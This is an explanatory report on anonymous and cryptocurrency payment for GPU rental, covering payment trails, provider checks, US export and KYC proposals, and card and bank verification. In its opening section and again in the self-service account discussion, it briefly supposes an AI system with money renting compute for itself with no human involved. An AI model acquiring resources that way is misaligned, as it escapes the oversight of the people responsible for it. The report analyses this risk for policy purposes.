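# Restricting anonymous and cryptocurrency payment for GPU rental

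## How GPU rental is paid for and what a payment reveals

Compute providers are companies that rent out AI chips in data centers, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs). Customers use the chips over the internet and pay by the hour or under a contract. At many providers, a customer can open an account online, add money and run a program on a powerful chip the same day.

Some providers accept payments that don't carry the payer's name, such as cryptocurrency or prepaid cards loaded with cash. Proposals to restrict these payments address several concerns. US export rules keep the most advanced chips out of China and some other countries, but Heim and Egan (2023), in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)*, pointed out to the US Commerce Department that the rules of the time did not stop a Chinese company from renting the same chips remotely. Criminals can use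 rented chips to break passwords or run scams under a false name. An AI system with access to money might also rent computers for itself, with no human customer involved.

### Who rents out chips, and on what terms

The biggest sellers of computing are the general cloud companies. Businesses worldwide spent $168 billion on cloud infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, of which Amazon took 26 percent, Microsoft 19 and Google 16, according to Haranas's *Cloud Market Share Q3* (2026). Those figures cover every kind of cloud service, not just GPU rental. Specialist firms, often called neoclouds, concentrate on GPUs. The largest is CoreWeave, with 2 percent of the same total, and Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Market Share Trends* lists Crusoe, Nebius and Lambda among the other fast-growing ones. Marketplaces list machines that belong to many separate owners, who set their own prices. In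 a decentralized GPU marketplace, a shared blockchain matches renters with machines and processes the payment.

How a customer pays depends mostly on how much it buys. For the largest purchases, CoreWeave's *2025 Annual Report* describes contracts that last about five years on average and bring in most of the company's revenue. The customer commits to pay for a fixed amount of capacity whether or not it uses it. CoreWeave borrows against these contracts to build more data centers, so its lenders also want to know who signed and whether that company can pay. A customer can't sign such a contract anonymously, but it can still hide its identity behind a shell company (a registered company with little real business).

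Mid-sized customers pay by invoice. Google Cloud starts every new customer on a self-service account that it charges automatically. A customer can apply for monthly invoices, payable by check or wire transfer, if it has been a registered business for at least a year and expects to spend $40,000 or more annually. Smaller providers have lower thresholds. Runpod offers invoices for transactions above $5,000, according to its *Billing overview*.

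Self-service accounts come below that, and nearly all the argument about anonymous payment concerns them. A Runpod customer can start with $10 of credit, bought by card or cryptocurrency. The company caps a new account's spending at $80 an hour and raises the limit as the account builds up a history. If an Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, rents for $2 an hour, the cap covers forty of them. Running flat out, forty H100s would need about eighty years to perform 10^26 operations, the size of training run for which a 2023 US executive order on AI required reporting. One small account is therefore impractical for building a leading AI model, but it is enough for a scam or for an AI system that needs somewhere to run, and a patient customer can open many accounts.

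*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) argues that compute providers should keep records on customers and verify who they are. This recommendation is meant for the few large companies able to develop the most advanced systems, which already pay under their own names.

### Following a card payment

When a customer buys $50 of GPU credit with an ordinary credit card, the payment involves a cardholder, a merchant (here the compute provider), an issuer and an acquirer (Payment Expert, *The four-party card model*, 2026). The issuer is the bank that gave the customer the card, and the acquirer is the bank that lets the merchant accept cards. Visa and Mastercard connect the two banks but are not banks themselves.

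A GPU provider may never receive the card number a customer types into its website. For instance, the GPU marketplace Vast.ai says on its *Billing* page that it does not see, store or process card numbers, which go straight to Stripe, a payment processor. A provider typically gets back a reference number, the card's brand and last four digits, and whether the payment was approved. It also has whatever the customer entered when signing up, which may be little more than an email address. If the customer entered a name, the provider cannot tell from the approval alone whether it is real.

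The processor passes the payment to the acquirer, which sees the card number, the amount and the merchant. The acquirer checked the compute provider before letting it take cards, but it has no relationship with the person paying. The OCC's *Merchant Processing* handbook describes how US bank regulators treat acquiring as a separate activity from issuing cards. The acquirer sends the request to the card network, which needs only the opening digits of the card number to forward it. Those digits identify the issuing bank and usually the type of card. The issuer approves or declines, and its answer travels back to the merchant. If the issuer approves, its money goes to the acquirer, which deposits it in the merchant's account, according to Master Your Card's *How Credit Card Transactions Work*. The networks organize these transfers from issuers to acquirers every processing day, according to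 the Philadelphia Fed (2013).

Only the issuer can link the card number to a person. Before opening the account, it carried out know-your-customer (KYC) checks to establish the customer's identity, usually from a name, an address, a date of birth and an official document. The issuer therefore knows that a certain person paid a certain GPU company $50 on a certain evening, but not which chips they rented or for how long. The provider has those rental details but does not know who the person is.

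An investigator who wants to connect GPU use to a cardholder has to trace the provider's account to the processor's payment reference, and then to the cardholder's file at the bank. Each step may need a legal demand, and the bank may be in a country that responds slowly or not at all. Providers routinely keep their part of this trail. Heim and colleagues note that compute providers hold, at a minimum, billing information and basic technical data on how customers use the hardware, and say one use of such records is tracing who was responsible after an incident.

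A prepaid card can prevent a payment from being traced to a named person. The customer loads the card with money in advance, and some sellers don't record who buys such cards. A payment made with one can still be traced as far as the issuer, as with other cards, but the issuer has only a balance for that card number and no name.

### Following a cryptocurrency payment

Cryptocurrency payments are recorded on a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain together. Each entry shows an amount moving from one address to another. An address is a string of characters that works much like an account number, and spending the money there requires a secret key, which is held in a wallet. In a hosted wallet, a company, often a cryptocurrency exchange, holds the key for a customer it has identified, while in a self-custody wallet only the user holds it. The convenient choice for buying something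 priced in dollars is a stablecoin, a cryptocurrency meant to keep a fixed value, usually one dollar.

If the same customer pays the $50 in a stablecoin, the provider will often leave the transaction to a processor, as it does with cards. Vultr, a cloud company, uses BitPay. The processor shows the customer an address and an amount. The customer's wallet signs a transfer, and a public ledger permanently records the two addresses, the amount and the time. When the money arrives, the processor notifies the provider, which adds the credit.

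No step in that sequence requires a name, so whether anyone holds one depends on the companies at either end of the payment. If the money came from a hosted wallet, the company that runs the wallet can identify its owner, much as a card issuer could. The processor may also check identity. Runpod advises customers to set up an account with the payment company Crypto.com in advance and complete whatever KYC it requires, so Crypto.com holds the identity documents and Runpod does not. DigitalOcean, another cloud company, asks for a name and address before a customer can connect a wallet for stablecoin payments. A name the customer types in is weaker evidence than one a bank has checked against a passport. The company that issues the stablecoin sees addresses and can often freeze the units at one of them, but it normally does not know who controls an address unless that person is also its direct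 customer.

An ordinary card payment hides the payer's identity from the provider but not from the bank, while an anonymous payment hides it from everyone. A cryptocurrency payment may or may not be anonymous. Even a self-custody wallet leaves a public trail, and if that trail leads back to an exchange that has identified its customers, the payer's name may be traceable.

| Means of payment | Who can name the payer | What the provider usually sees | Can the payer reverse it? |
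|---|---|---|---|
| Bank transfer against an invoice | The bank and the provider | A company or personal name and a bank account | Rarely |
| Ordinary credit card | The issuer | A reference, the last four digits, any name the customer typed | Yes, by disputing the charge |
| Prepaid card with no recorded holder | Nobody | The same as for a credit card, and often the card type | Sometimes |
| Cryptocurrency from a hosted wallet | The wallet company | A confirmed payment | No |
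| Cryptocurrency from a self-custody wallet | Nobody, unless the processor checked | A confirmed payment | No |

### Why providers check customers at all

The right-hand column of the table helps explain how providers behave. When a thief buys GPU time with a stolen card, the cardholder eventually notices and disputes the charge. The issuer takes the money back from the acquirer, which takes it back from the provider, usually plus a fee. By then the provider has used the electricity and can no longer sell those hours to someone else. If the provider cannot pay, the acquirer bears the loss, so acquirers have a reason to watch merchants with many disputed charges.

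GPU time also attracts thieves more than most online services do, because they can turn somebody else's credit into money by mining, the computation that earns new units of some cryptocurrencies. Free credit attracts the same people. In an early post about *Vast.ai* on a machine-learning forum, a staff member announced that the marketplace had cut its $20 sign-up credit to $2, and that any increase would depend on the balance between legitimate users and people who only wanted to mine with it.

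Providers therefore check the cards customers use. DigitalOcean may place a temporary hold on a new card to confirm with the issuing bank that it is genuine, and it refuses prepaid and virtual cards. Genesis Cloud, a GPU provider, accepts only cards with 3D Secure, a system in which the issuer asks the cardholder to confirm the purchase, for instance with a code or in a banking app. Panchal writes in *Payment Method Requirements for Genesis Cloud Services* that the company does this to prevent fraud, and that by default it also rejects prepaid cards and any card already attached to another customer's account. Runpod accepts prepaid cards but requires at least $100 per transaction.

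DigitalOcean's *Payment Methods* page says the company uses payment information to verify who customers are and to keep out spammers and bots, and Vultr gives almost the same account. But the provider learns only that a bank stands behind the card and, with 3D Secure, that the person paying probably controls it. Any solvent customer using their own card will pass, including one whom export rules bar from the chips. The KYC scheme that Heim and Egan propose would go further by requiring providers to verify the identity of customers above a threshold of computing use, monitor for evasion, and restrict access where they found a national security risk.

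Cryptocurrency removes most of the commercial reason for even the weaker check. Nobody can dispute a confirmed transfer, so the provider keeps the money whoever sent it. Refunds can be restricted too. Vast.ai will refund unspent credit bought by card, but not credit bought with cryptocurrency. Some reasons to check customers remain, because those who send spam or attack other networks cause the provider trouble however they paid, and payment companies have their own legal duties to know whom they deal with. But a provider has hardly any business reason to ask for the name of a customer who pays in advance in a stablecoin and trains a model without causing trouble.

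## What governments and researchers have proposed

Providers gain little by asking who sent a stablecoin payment, so a requirement to ask would probably have to come from government. The mildest law would require providers to record how each customer paid, which would give investigators a lead. A stricter law would treat some payments as a warning sign and require providers to check those customers more closely before renting them chips. A still stricter one would require providers to refuse payments from prepaid cards and from wallets that no company can link to a name. Under the strictest approach, payment companies would enforce the refusal by cutting off card payments to providers that keep taking anonymous money.

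None of the main American texts bans anonymous payment outright. A 2021 executive order and the rule the Commerce Department proposed under it in 2024 address payment through record-keeping. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) goes further by treating unclear funding as a warning sign. The 2026 export rules are stricter than any of these about who may use the chips, but they depend on who owns the customer, not on how it pays. Some providers, such as DigitalOcean, refuse prepaid cards, but by their own choice and mostly because of fraud.

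### Recording how customers pay

President Trump signed Executive Order 13984 on January 19, 2021, the day before his first term ended. It dealt with hacking, not AI. Foreign attackers were renting American servers, working from them and moving on before investigators could obtain the records. The order instructed the Commerce Department to write rules requiring American sellers of infrastructure as a service (IaaS) to verify the identity of foreign customers and keep records on them. IaaS is computing power and storage that customers rent over the internet, and it includes GPU rental.

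The order requires sellers to record each customer's name, address, national identification number and contact details, along with the "means and source of payment". Its examples of payment information include the bank, a credit card or account number, transaction identifiers and a "virtual currency wallet or wallet address identifier". The drafters evidently expected some customers to pay in cryptocurrency and did not try to stop them. They wanted the wallet address, which may lead an investigator to an exchange that knows who the owner is.

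That list fits poorly with how small GPU providers take payment. Vast.ai never sees its customers' card numbers, and Runpod leaves identity checks on its cryptocurrency customers to Crypto.com. To keep the records themselves, such companies would have to start collecting data they now avoid, and the stored card numbers would attract thieves. It would be simpler for the payment processor to keep the details and for the provider to keep the reference number that links to them. Investigators would lose little, provided the processor kept the details long enough.

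The Commerce Department took three years to propose a rule. In *Commerce Department Proposes Sweeping Know Your Customer & Other Requirements*, Slack, Duffy and colleagues describe a program much like the one banks run. Each American provider would have to collect at least the names, addresses, email addresses, telephone numbers, internet addresses and "payment information" of its foreign customers. If the customer was a company, the provider would also have to look into its foreign beneficial owners, the people who control it in practice or own at least 25 percent of it. The provider would have to form a reasonable belief about who these people really were. If it couldn't, it would have to respond, for example by monitoring the account more closely or closing it. It would have to keep the records for at least two years after the account closed or the customer last used it.

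The definition of covered services included free trials, so a foreign customer with $10 of credit would have come under the same program as one spending millions. If that customer had used a prepaid card with no recorded holder, the provider would have noted the card and could still have accepted it, because proof of identity had to come from another source. The payment record would mainly have helped the provider compare accounts. If one card or wallet had paid for six accounts in six names, the provider would have had reason to doubt all six.

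The proposal would have let Commerce prohibit or restrict access for foreign persons or whole jurisdictions that used American cloud services for cyberattacks, for up to a year at a time with extensions. This power applied to people and countries, not to kinds of payment. Providers would also have had to report transactions that could let a foreign customer train a large AI model useful for such attacks. Foreign resellers of American cloud services would have needed programs of their own, and a provider that found a reseller without one would have had 30 days to end the relationship. A violation could have cost a provider $250,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever was greater, and a willful violation could have led to prison.

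The case for the rule was that American cloud companies had no duty to verify their customers, as Egan and Heim had pointed out the year before. Slack and colleagues, who advise technology companies, called the requirements potentially burdensome and noted that such regulation is more familiar in finance. Commerce asked commenters whether small businesses would find a program harder to set up. In GPU rental they probably would, since small specialist firms compete there with Amazon and Google, which already have compliance departments. Limiting the duty to foreigners was also difficult, because a provider can't tell which customers are foreign without checking, and a customer who wants to avoid the check can claim to be American. In practice, providers would have had to ask every customer for some information.

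Comments on the proposal closed on April 29, 2024, and the Biden administration left office the following January without issuing a final rule. President Trump then revoked the 2023 executive order on AI, one of the two orders on which the proposal rested, but left his own 2021 order in place. Commerce has since regulated remote use of chips through export licensing, which does not depend on a cloud company's customer files. In November 2026 the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the part of the Treasury that polices money laundering, withdrew a proposal that would have collected identifying information on many more cross-border transfers and covered cryptocurrency, according to Law360's *FinCEN Scraps Unpopular Cross-Border Recordkeeping Plan*.

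### Unclear funding as a warning sign

Egan and Heim, who advised Commerce on rented chips, designed their scheme for far fewer customers than the 2024 proposal would have covered. Providers would check customers only as they approached the amount of computing used to train a leading model, so someone renting a few GPUs for an evening would not be checked. They suggested starting at the level of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, and cited an estimate that it had cost $50 million to train. Only a handful of models would have reached that level at the time. Providers could apply the threshold without looking at customers' data, because they bill by the chip-hour and can convert chip-hours into a total number of operations.

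Above the limit, the provider collects a company's proof of incorporation, registered address, directors and tax number, along with each beneficial owner's date and place of birth, nationality, home address and government identification number. It checks these details against public registries and asks for a general description of what the computing is for. The details collected do not include a bank account, card number or wallet address.

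Egan and Heim suggest factors that could mark a customer as high-risk, in which case the provider would report it to the government. Some are obvious, such as being on a US sanctions list, and others are circumstantial, such as large flows of data to a country of concern. Another factor is an unclear source of capital or funding. A customer with unclear funding might have to explain where its money came from or lose access.

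Unclear funding and anonymous payment are different problems. A shell company can hide who funds it while paying by bank transfer from an account in its own name, and a start-up with publicly known investors can pay in stablecoins. For a training run costing tens of millions of dollars, asking about the source of funding is more useful than asking about the payment method, since hardly anyone pays for one with prepaid cards. Asking about funding is of little use for a $50 account, whose holder has no investors or financial statements to show.

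American export regulations have long included a list of red flags for exporters, one of which is a customer willing to pay cash for a very expensive item that would normally be financed. This guidance is for people selling goods, such as a rack of servers, but the reasoning also applies to rental. It is unusual for a new customer to offer several hundred thousand dollars in stablecoins up front for capacity that other companies buy on monthly invoices. The customer may have an innocent reason, since some cryptocurrency companies hold most of their money in stablecoins. A fair argument for treating such payments as a warning sign, rather than banning them, is that it leaves room for innocent explanations.

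Egan and Heim set the limit high because customer checks have been expensive in banking. They cite an estimate that financial institutions spent $40.7 billion on compliance with financial crime rules in the US in 2022, and $274.1 billion worldwide. With a limit near GPT-4's training compute, the duty to check customers would fall on a few large providers that could afford it. It would also exempt ordinary customers, including those who pay anonymously for harmless reasons.

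Banking also shows how such rules fail. For more than a decade after the US Bank Secrecy Act took effect in the early 1970s, regulators did not enforce its reporting requirements and banks largely ignored them. After the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty in 1985, reports rose sharply, and so did efforts to evade them. Banks had to report cash transactions above $10,000, so people broke larger sums into smaller ones, a practice called structuring, which Congress made a crime. Egan and Heim expect AI developers to similarly divide a big training run into parts that each stay below the limit. Providers would have to spot one customer posing as several. They might also need to share information with each other, which US antitrust law may restrict.

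The scheme does not cover small accounts, where anonymous payment is most common, and lowering the limit enough to include them would lose its main advantage. Egan and Heim acknowledge that some dangerous models, including ones relevant to chemical weapons or hacking, need little computing, and they leave those to other safeguards. Password breaking and scams also use far less computing than the limit.

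### Checking who owns the customer

Before 2026, American export controls barely applied to GPU rental. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers the controls, issued an opinion in 2009 that providing computing power through the cloud is not an export, and repeated that position in 2014. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, explains that a data center could therefore let customers remotely use chips that nobody could ship to them without a license.

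Congress has tried to change this by statute. A Remote Access Security Act passed the House in 2024 but stalled in the Senate (Carnegie Endowment, 2026). The House passed a revised version on January 12, 2026. According to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*, it would let the bureau regulate foreigners' use of controlled items through the internet or cloud services. The House text of the *Remote Access Security Act* (U.S. Congress) covers access on a "purposeful, knowing, reckless, or negligent basis". Including negligence could matter for payments, because a provider that rents many chips to a customer it has made no effort to identify might have trouble arguing that it took reasonable care.

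The bill has bipartisan support, but industry groups and foreign governments are wary of giving the U.S. government broad power over a service that crosses borders. The law firm Crowell & Moring expects it to add paperwork. Wise (2026) writes in *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries Remote Access* that companies would need to verify customers and document individual transactions. That documentation might include payment records.

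In June, the advocacy group FDD Action (2026) argued for adding remote access to the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the statute behind the bureau's chip rules. It and other supporters of legislation say that foreign adversaries can train AI models on controlled American chips over the internet, and that the bureau has no authority to require a license for this. The amendment would give any rule about customers or their payments a clearer legal basis.

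Meanwhile, the Bureau of Industry and Security used its existing powers over chips to set conditions on their later users. In January 2026, its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* loosened the policy on exporting some chips, such as Nvidia's H200, to China. The bureau reviews these applications case by case, where before it presumed a refusal. The exporter must certify that the buyer will use "rigorous" KYC procedures to keep unauthorized parties from using the chips remotely, and the application must describe those procedures. It must also list remote users who are in China, Russia, Iran or five other countries, or whose ultimate parent company is there.

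The Chinese buyer, which may be a cloud company renting the chips to others, is therefore largely responsible for checking customers. The bureau can confirm an applicant's claims by any method it thinks appropriate, but American officials will have difficulty inspecting a Chinese company's customer files. Payment records might help an auditor check those files, since the customers listed should match the payers, but the rule's stated conditions concern who the users are and where they and their parent companies are located.

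The larger change was the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim final rule that took effect on November 19, 2026. Such a rule binds companies immediately, while the agency collects comments. The bureau's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), credits the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing the rule.

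The rule requires a license to export advanced chips, or to transfer them within a foreign country, when the party involved knows they will go into a data center that rents a significant volume of computing to certain companies. These companies have their headquarters, or an ultimate parent company, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. A data center that starts serving such customers after receiving its chips also needs a license, and a data center that was already serving them has 90 days to get one. The rule exempts the recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies.

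Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold for a significant volume as 12,000,000 in total processing performance (TPP), the measure of chip speed in US export rules. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so about 760 of them would reach the threshold. Renting that many at $2 an hour each would cost about $1,500 an hour. The total is counted across a single data center, or across several that share work and data as a unified whole.

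TPP measures how fast the chips are, whereas the limit in Egan and Heim's scheme is based on the total work they have done. A Chinese company could rent 700 H100s for years without reaching the TPP threshold, but would exceed it by renting 800 for a weekend. It would take 760 H100s about four years to perform 10^26 operations. Runpod's spending cap for a new account allows about forty H100s, roughly a twentieth of the TPP threshold. The rule will therefore hardly affect the self-service accounts where people pay anonymously, unless an operator finds that many of them belong to one company.

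Above the threshold, however, the rule makes anonymity difficult. Data centers and chip exporters must perform "robust due diligence" on each customer and find out whether anyone in the listed countries owns or controls it, even through other companies. An operator can't do that for a customer it knows only as a wallet address. Under American export law, knowledge also includes awareness that something is highly probable, and officials can infer it from a company's deliberate avoidance of the facts. An operator that took a large anonymous payment without asking questions would therefore have trouble claiming ignorance later.

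Payment records could also help operators check who owns a customer. If a Singaporean company rents a thousand GPUs and a Chinese firm pays its invoices by bank transfer, the operator has a reason to check for Chinese ownership. A payment from a self-custody wallet would not give it one. But the license requirement itself depends on the customer's headquarters, its parent company and the amount of computing, not on how the customer pays.

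Comments on the rule are due by January 19, 2027. Morrison Foerster identifies the threshold and how computing counts toward it as key issues for industry comments. Commenters could also propose requiring operators to check payment methods.

| Text | Standing in December 2026 | Whose identity or ownership matters | Treatment of payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 13984 (2021) | An instruction to Commerce to write rules | Foreign cloud customers | Record it, including wallet addresses |
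| Commerce proposal (2024) | No final rule by the end of the Biden administration | Foreign cloud customers, including trial users | Record it |
| Egan and Heim | Research proposal | Customers near the scale of GPT-4's training | Warning sign if funding is unclear |
| January 2026 export rule | In force | Remote users of chips that the US licenses for China | No separate payment test in the license conditions |
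| Remote Access Security Act | Passed the House in January 2026 | Foreign users of controlled chips | Possible transaction records |
| November 2026 export rule | In force, open for comment | Chinese and other listed customers above 12,000,000 TPP | Not part of the license test |

### Rules outside the United States

China's Anti-Telecom and Online Fraud Law, in force since December 2022, requires companies that sell cloud services or host servers to obtain users' real identity information at sign-up and to refuse service to anyone who won't provide it, however they pay. Under such a law, checking payments is mainly useful for catching people who signed up with somebody else's documents.

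The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its training has used more than 10^25 operations. The developer must then notify the European Commission, but a company that rented out the chips does not have to. The EU's Digital Services Act requires online marketplaces that connect traders with consumers to collect the traders' payment account details. A GPU marketplace covered by that law must therefore know where it sends the money for a rented machine, but those details do not identify the customer who rented it.

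American rules may matter more than local ones for data centers in Singapore. The November rule requires a license to export advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, because the bureau considers the risk of diversion there unusually high. Companies with American headquarters or an American parent are exempt if they meet reporting requirements. The bureau also threatens consequences, including import restrictions and tighter licensing, for countries that tolerate evasion.

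Egan and Heim favored a more cooperative approach. A strict American rule could push customers toward foreign providers, which is partly why they opposed a blanket ban on Chinese use of American cloud services. They also saw value in keeping those customers, because a provider can cut off access to a rented chip at any time, whereas an exported chip can't be recalled. Their model for cooperation was the Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 countries founded in 1989. It sets common standards for banks' customer checks and lists countries that fail to apply them, and its members then treat business from those countries with extra care. A similar arrangement for computing would have to cover the places where small providers and their customers can easily move.

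## Tying the account to a bank account or card, and limiting prepaid cards

A payment rule simple enough for small providers would require the holder of a GPU account to also hold the card or bank account that pays for it. None of the American texts goes that far, although the 2024 Commerce proposal would have put a verified name and a payment record in the same file. To apply this rule, a provider must establish who the customer is, say from a passport or a company register, and then check that the money comes from that customer. Banks and card companies already offer checks that help with the second step, but they built them to stop fraud and misdirected transfers, so passing one is weaker evidence of identity than it looks.

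### Matching the address and name on a card

Suppose a customer has shown a provider a passport in the name of Maria Silva and now wants to buy $100 of credit by card. Maria enters the card number and a billing address. The provider's payment processor uses an address verification service (AVS) to send that address to the card issuer with the payment request, and the issuer compares it with the one on file. Chase's *AVS and card verification codes* groups the possible results into a full match, a partial match (only the street or only the postcode), no match, and no answer because the issuer is offline or doesn't support the check. When nothing matches, Chase suggests that the merchant consider declining the payment or verifying it another way.

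According to Rapyd's *Understanding AVS Mismatch helps you recover lost revenue from failed transactions*, the system compares only the numbers in the billing address and ignores the cardholder's name, city and phone number. A full match therefore shows only that the customer knows the card's billing address. Maria could pass the check with her husband's card if they live together, and a thief could pass with a stolen card if they also had the billing address. A bank can also approve a charge when the address check fails, so the provider needs its own rule for that case.

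The address check can pass fraudulent orders and fail honest customers. Riskified's *Reducing credit card declines from AVS mismatch* says that 80 percent of the AVS-supported orders the company declined had a full or partial match. Riskified sells fraud screening to online shops, and it counted orders it found suspicious, not proven frauds, so the figure isn't a miss rate. Still, a shop relying on the address alone would have accepted most of those orders. Honest customers fail the check when they mistype a street or forget to tell the bank that they have moved. Mastercard warns that such errors lead merchants to decline legitimate sales, but gives no rate.

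Most countries don't take part in the check, which is the larger problem for a global business. Adyen, a payment processor, lists the United States, Canada, the United Kingdom and, for Visa cards only, Europe as the places where issuers must support it. If a provider insisted on a full match, it would turn away nearly everyone else. If it accepted "not supported" as a pass, the rule wouldn't screen cards from most of the world. Redo's *AVS mismatch, the response codes and the decline decision* recommends a graded policy because a blanket refusal rejects many real customers from abroad to stop a small amount of fraud.

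Visa and Mastercard also run services that let a merchant ask an issuer whether a name matches a card, though not every issuer responds. These services come closer to what the rule needs, because if the issuer confirms "Maria Silva", the provider can compare a name the bank has already checked with the one on the passport. Nicknames, married names and names transliterated from another alphabet will still cause false mismatches.

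Company cards can also fail to match the account they pay for. The card may be in an employee's name while the GPU account is in the company's, and the billing address may be a head office where the engineer renting the chips doesn't work. A graduate student may also pay for a laboratory's account with a personal card and claim the money back later. A rule that the payer must be the account holder would block both kinds of payment. A workable rule would let an organization register several payers and require its link to each to be verified.

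### Asking the issuer to confirm the cardholder

3D Secure, which Genesis Cloud requires, adds a check that the cardholder consents to the payment. The provider's checkout page sends the issuer details of the purchase and of the customer's device. If the payment looks routine, the issuer may approve it without contacting the cardholder. Otherwise it asks the cardholder to confirm, often with a code. The provider gets a result and a cryptographic proof that it can attach to the payment, but not the cardholder's name.

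A confirmed payment shows that someone with access to the cardholder's phone or banking app agreed to it, which is much harder to fake than an address. Providers also have a commercial reason to want confirmation, because the card issuer usually bears the loss if the cardholder later disputes the payment as fraudulent. Since 2019, EU law has required most online card payments to be authenticated with two independent factors, such as a password and a phone. Exceptions include many payments under €30 and larger ones that the bank judges low-risk.

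A borrowed card easily passes authentication. The lender receives the code and passes it on, and the issuer records a properly authenticated payment. The lender could be a parent helping a student or a stranger who takes a fee, and the provider can't tell which. In companies, a finance manager may have the phone that receives the code while an engineer manages the GPU account, so an honest payment stalls until the two talk.

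A virtual card is a number that an issuer generates for one purchase or one merchant and charges to an ordinary account. Confirmation works with many of them, and the issuer knows who the holder is. But the provider sees a new number each time, so it can't easily tell that one person has paid for several accounts.

The best evidence on how well confirmation works concerns fraud. The European Banking Authority and the European Central Bank reported in 2024 that fraud rates on card payments were about ten times higher when the other party was outside the European Economic Area, where banks may not have to authenticate the payer. Some of that gap may come from other differences between domestic and foreign payments. The figure also depends on cardholders complaining, and a person who lends a card willingly doesn't complain, so it is weak evidence of how often the payer and the customer are different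 people.

### Proving control of a bank account

Unlike a card payment, a bank transfer normally arrives with the sender's name. For customers who buy small amounts, a provider can link the bank account once and charge it afterwards. To link it, the customer either logs in to the bank through an intermediary or receives a deposit of a few cents and reports its amount or a code attached to it. Either method shows that the customer can see the account's statements, but a bookkeeper or spouse often can too, so the provider also has to check the name on the account.

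In Europe, before a euro transfer leaves, the sender's bank can now ask the recipient's bank whether the name and account number belong together. The response is a match, a close match, no match, or a code meaning that the check wasn't possible. According to nocash.ro, a Romanian site about payments, the EU's Instant Payments Regulation requires about 3,700 payment companies to offer this check, called verification of payee.

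The service protects people who send money, so the GPU provider, which normally receives it, can use the check only when it is the sender, as it is when it makes the test deposit. It enters "Maria Silva" as the recipient and learns whether the account is hers. A close match is especially useful because it gives the provider a name to compare with the passport or company register. PKO Bank Polski's *Safer euro payments* (2026) explains that when the names differ slightly, for example in word order or in a company's legal suffix, the bank returns the account holder's full name.

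Early results show how many customers a strict rule might reject. At Swan, a French payments company, 60 percent of checks on outgoing transfers in one of the first months found a match, 18.5 percent found a close match, and 6.6 percent couldn't be completed. That leaves about 15 percent with no match, though most of those senders were presumably paying the people they meant to pay. At those rates, a provider that accepted only exact matches would refuse two customers in five, and one that also accepted close matches would refuse about one in five. The rates have since improved in places. LUXHUB, a Luxembourg company that responds to such queries on behalf of banks, has reported full or close matches above 90 percent since December 2025. Customers typing their own names should do better still.

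Name checks will work less well for companies. The Euro Banking Association's *Verification of Payee* points out that banks share no common method for handling typing errors or variations in company names, and that businesses with several trading names run a higher risk of rejection. AI start-ups often sign up under a product name but bank under their registered name. Other countries have similar systems, including Australia, where people used the system more than 150 million times in its first year, according to Australian Payments Plus' *Businesses come on board as Confirmation of Payee enters its second year* (2026), and businesses increasingly use it too. The United States has no universal equivalent, and its rules for online bank debits require merchants to check that a new account number is valid, but not who owns the account.

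Requiring a bank account with a matching name comes closest of the available methods to satisfying the rule, though a shell company with its own account would still pass.

### When the payment method changes

A check at sign-up covers only the card the customer used that day. If someone later replaces it with a stranger's card, the person the provider verified is no longer the one paying. The provider therefore has to repeat the check whenever someone adds a card or bank account, and probably also when the account's spending jumps.

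Ordinary billing makes it hard to recheck the payer at every charge or card change. Many providers charge a saved card automatically when credit runs low, and under EU rules a charge that the merchant starts under an earlier agreement generally needs no new confirmation. Card networks also send merchants the new number when a bank replaces an expired card, so that subscriptions don't lapse. A provider that treated every new number as a new payer would interrupt customers whose bank had only replaced their card, possibly days into a training run. It would be better to recheck when the issuing bank, the country or the name changes.

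Each recheck may wrongly refuse an honest customer. If a check wrongly fails 2 percent of the time and the failures are independent, a customer checked five times a year has about a 10 percent chance of at least one wrongful refusal. Rechecking the payment also does not show who is using the account. Someone who verifies an account and then hands over the password can keep paying with their own card, and every recheck will succeed.

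### Recognizing a prepaid card

A limit on prepaid cards is easy to enforce because a provider can recognize these cards from the first six to eight digits of the card number, which also route the payment to the issuer. Card networks and data companies keep tables that label each range of numbers as credit, debit or prepaid. Payment processors look up the number and pass the label on, so even a provider that never sees card numbers can refuse a prepaid card before granting any credit.

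The label describes the product fairly reliably, but it fails when a table is out of date or a processor returns "unknown", and the provider then has to choose between losing a sale and letting the card through. A more serious weakness is that "prepaid" doesn't mean "anonymous". Employers pay wages onto prepaid cards, governments pay benefits onto them, and some financial apps give fully identified customers a card from a prepaid range. A provider that refuses all prepaid cards also refuses these people. Conversely, a virtual card that draws on a credit line may be labelled credit even though the provider can learn no more about its holder than it could about a prepaid card's.

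Some processors also report whether a prepaid card can be reloaded and whether it is a gift card or a payroll card. Under American banking rules, these details largely correspond to whether anyone has checked the holder's identity.

### What sellers of prepaid cards must already do

In 2016, US bank regulators told banks to identify the holder of any prepaid card that can be reloaded or that gives access to credit. A card bought in a shop can't normally be reloaded until its owner registers it. A gift card that can be loaded only once needs no such check. A provider that wanted to exclude anonymous payers could therefore accept reloadable prepaid cards and refuse other prepaid cards, if its payment processor reports which cards are reloadable.

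FinCEN set the dollar limits in a 2011 rule. A company that runs a prepaid program must register, verify its customers' identities and keep records. The rule exempts cards holding up to $1,000 if users can't send money abroad with them, transfer money to other users or reload them from outside the banking system. Cards that work only at a particular merchant or group of merchants are exempt up to $2,000 a day. A shop that sells one person more than $10,000 of prepaid cards in a day has similar duties, unless it has procedures to prevent such sales.

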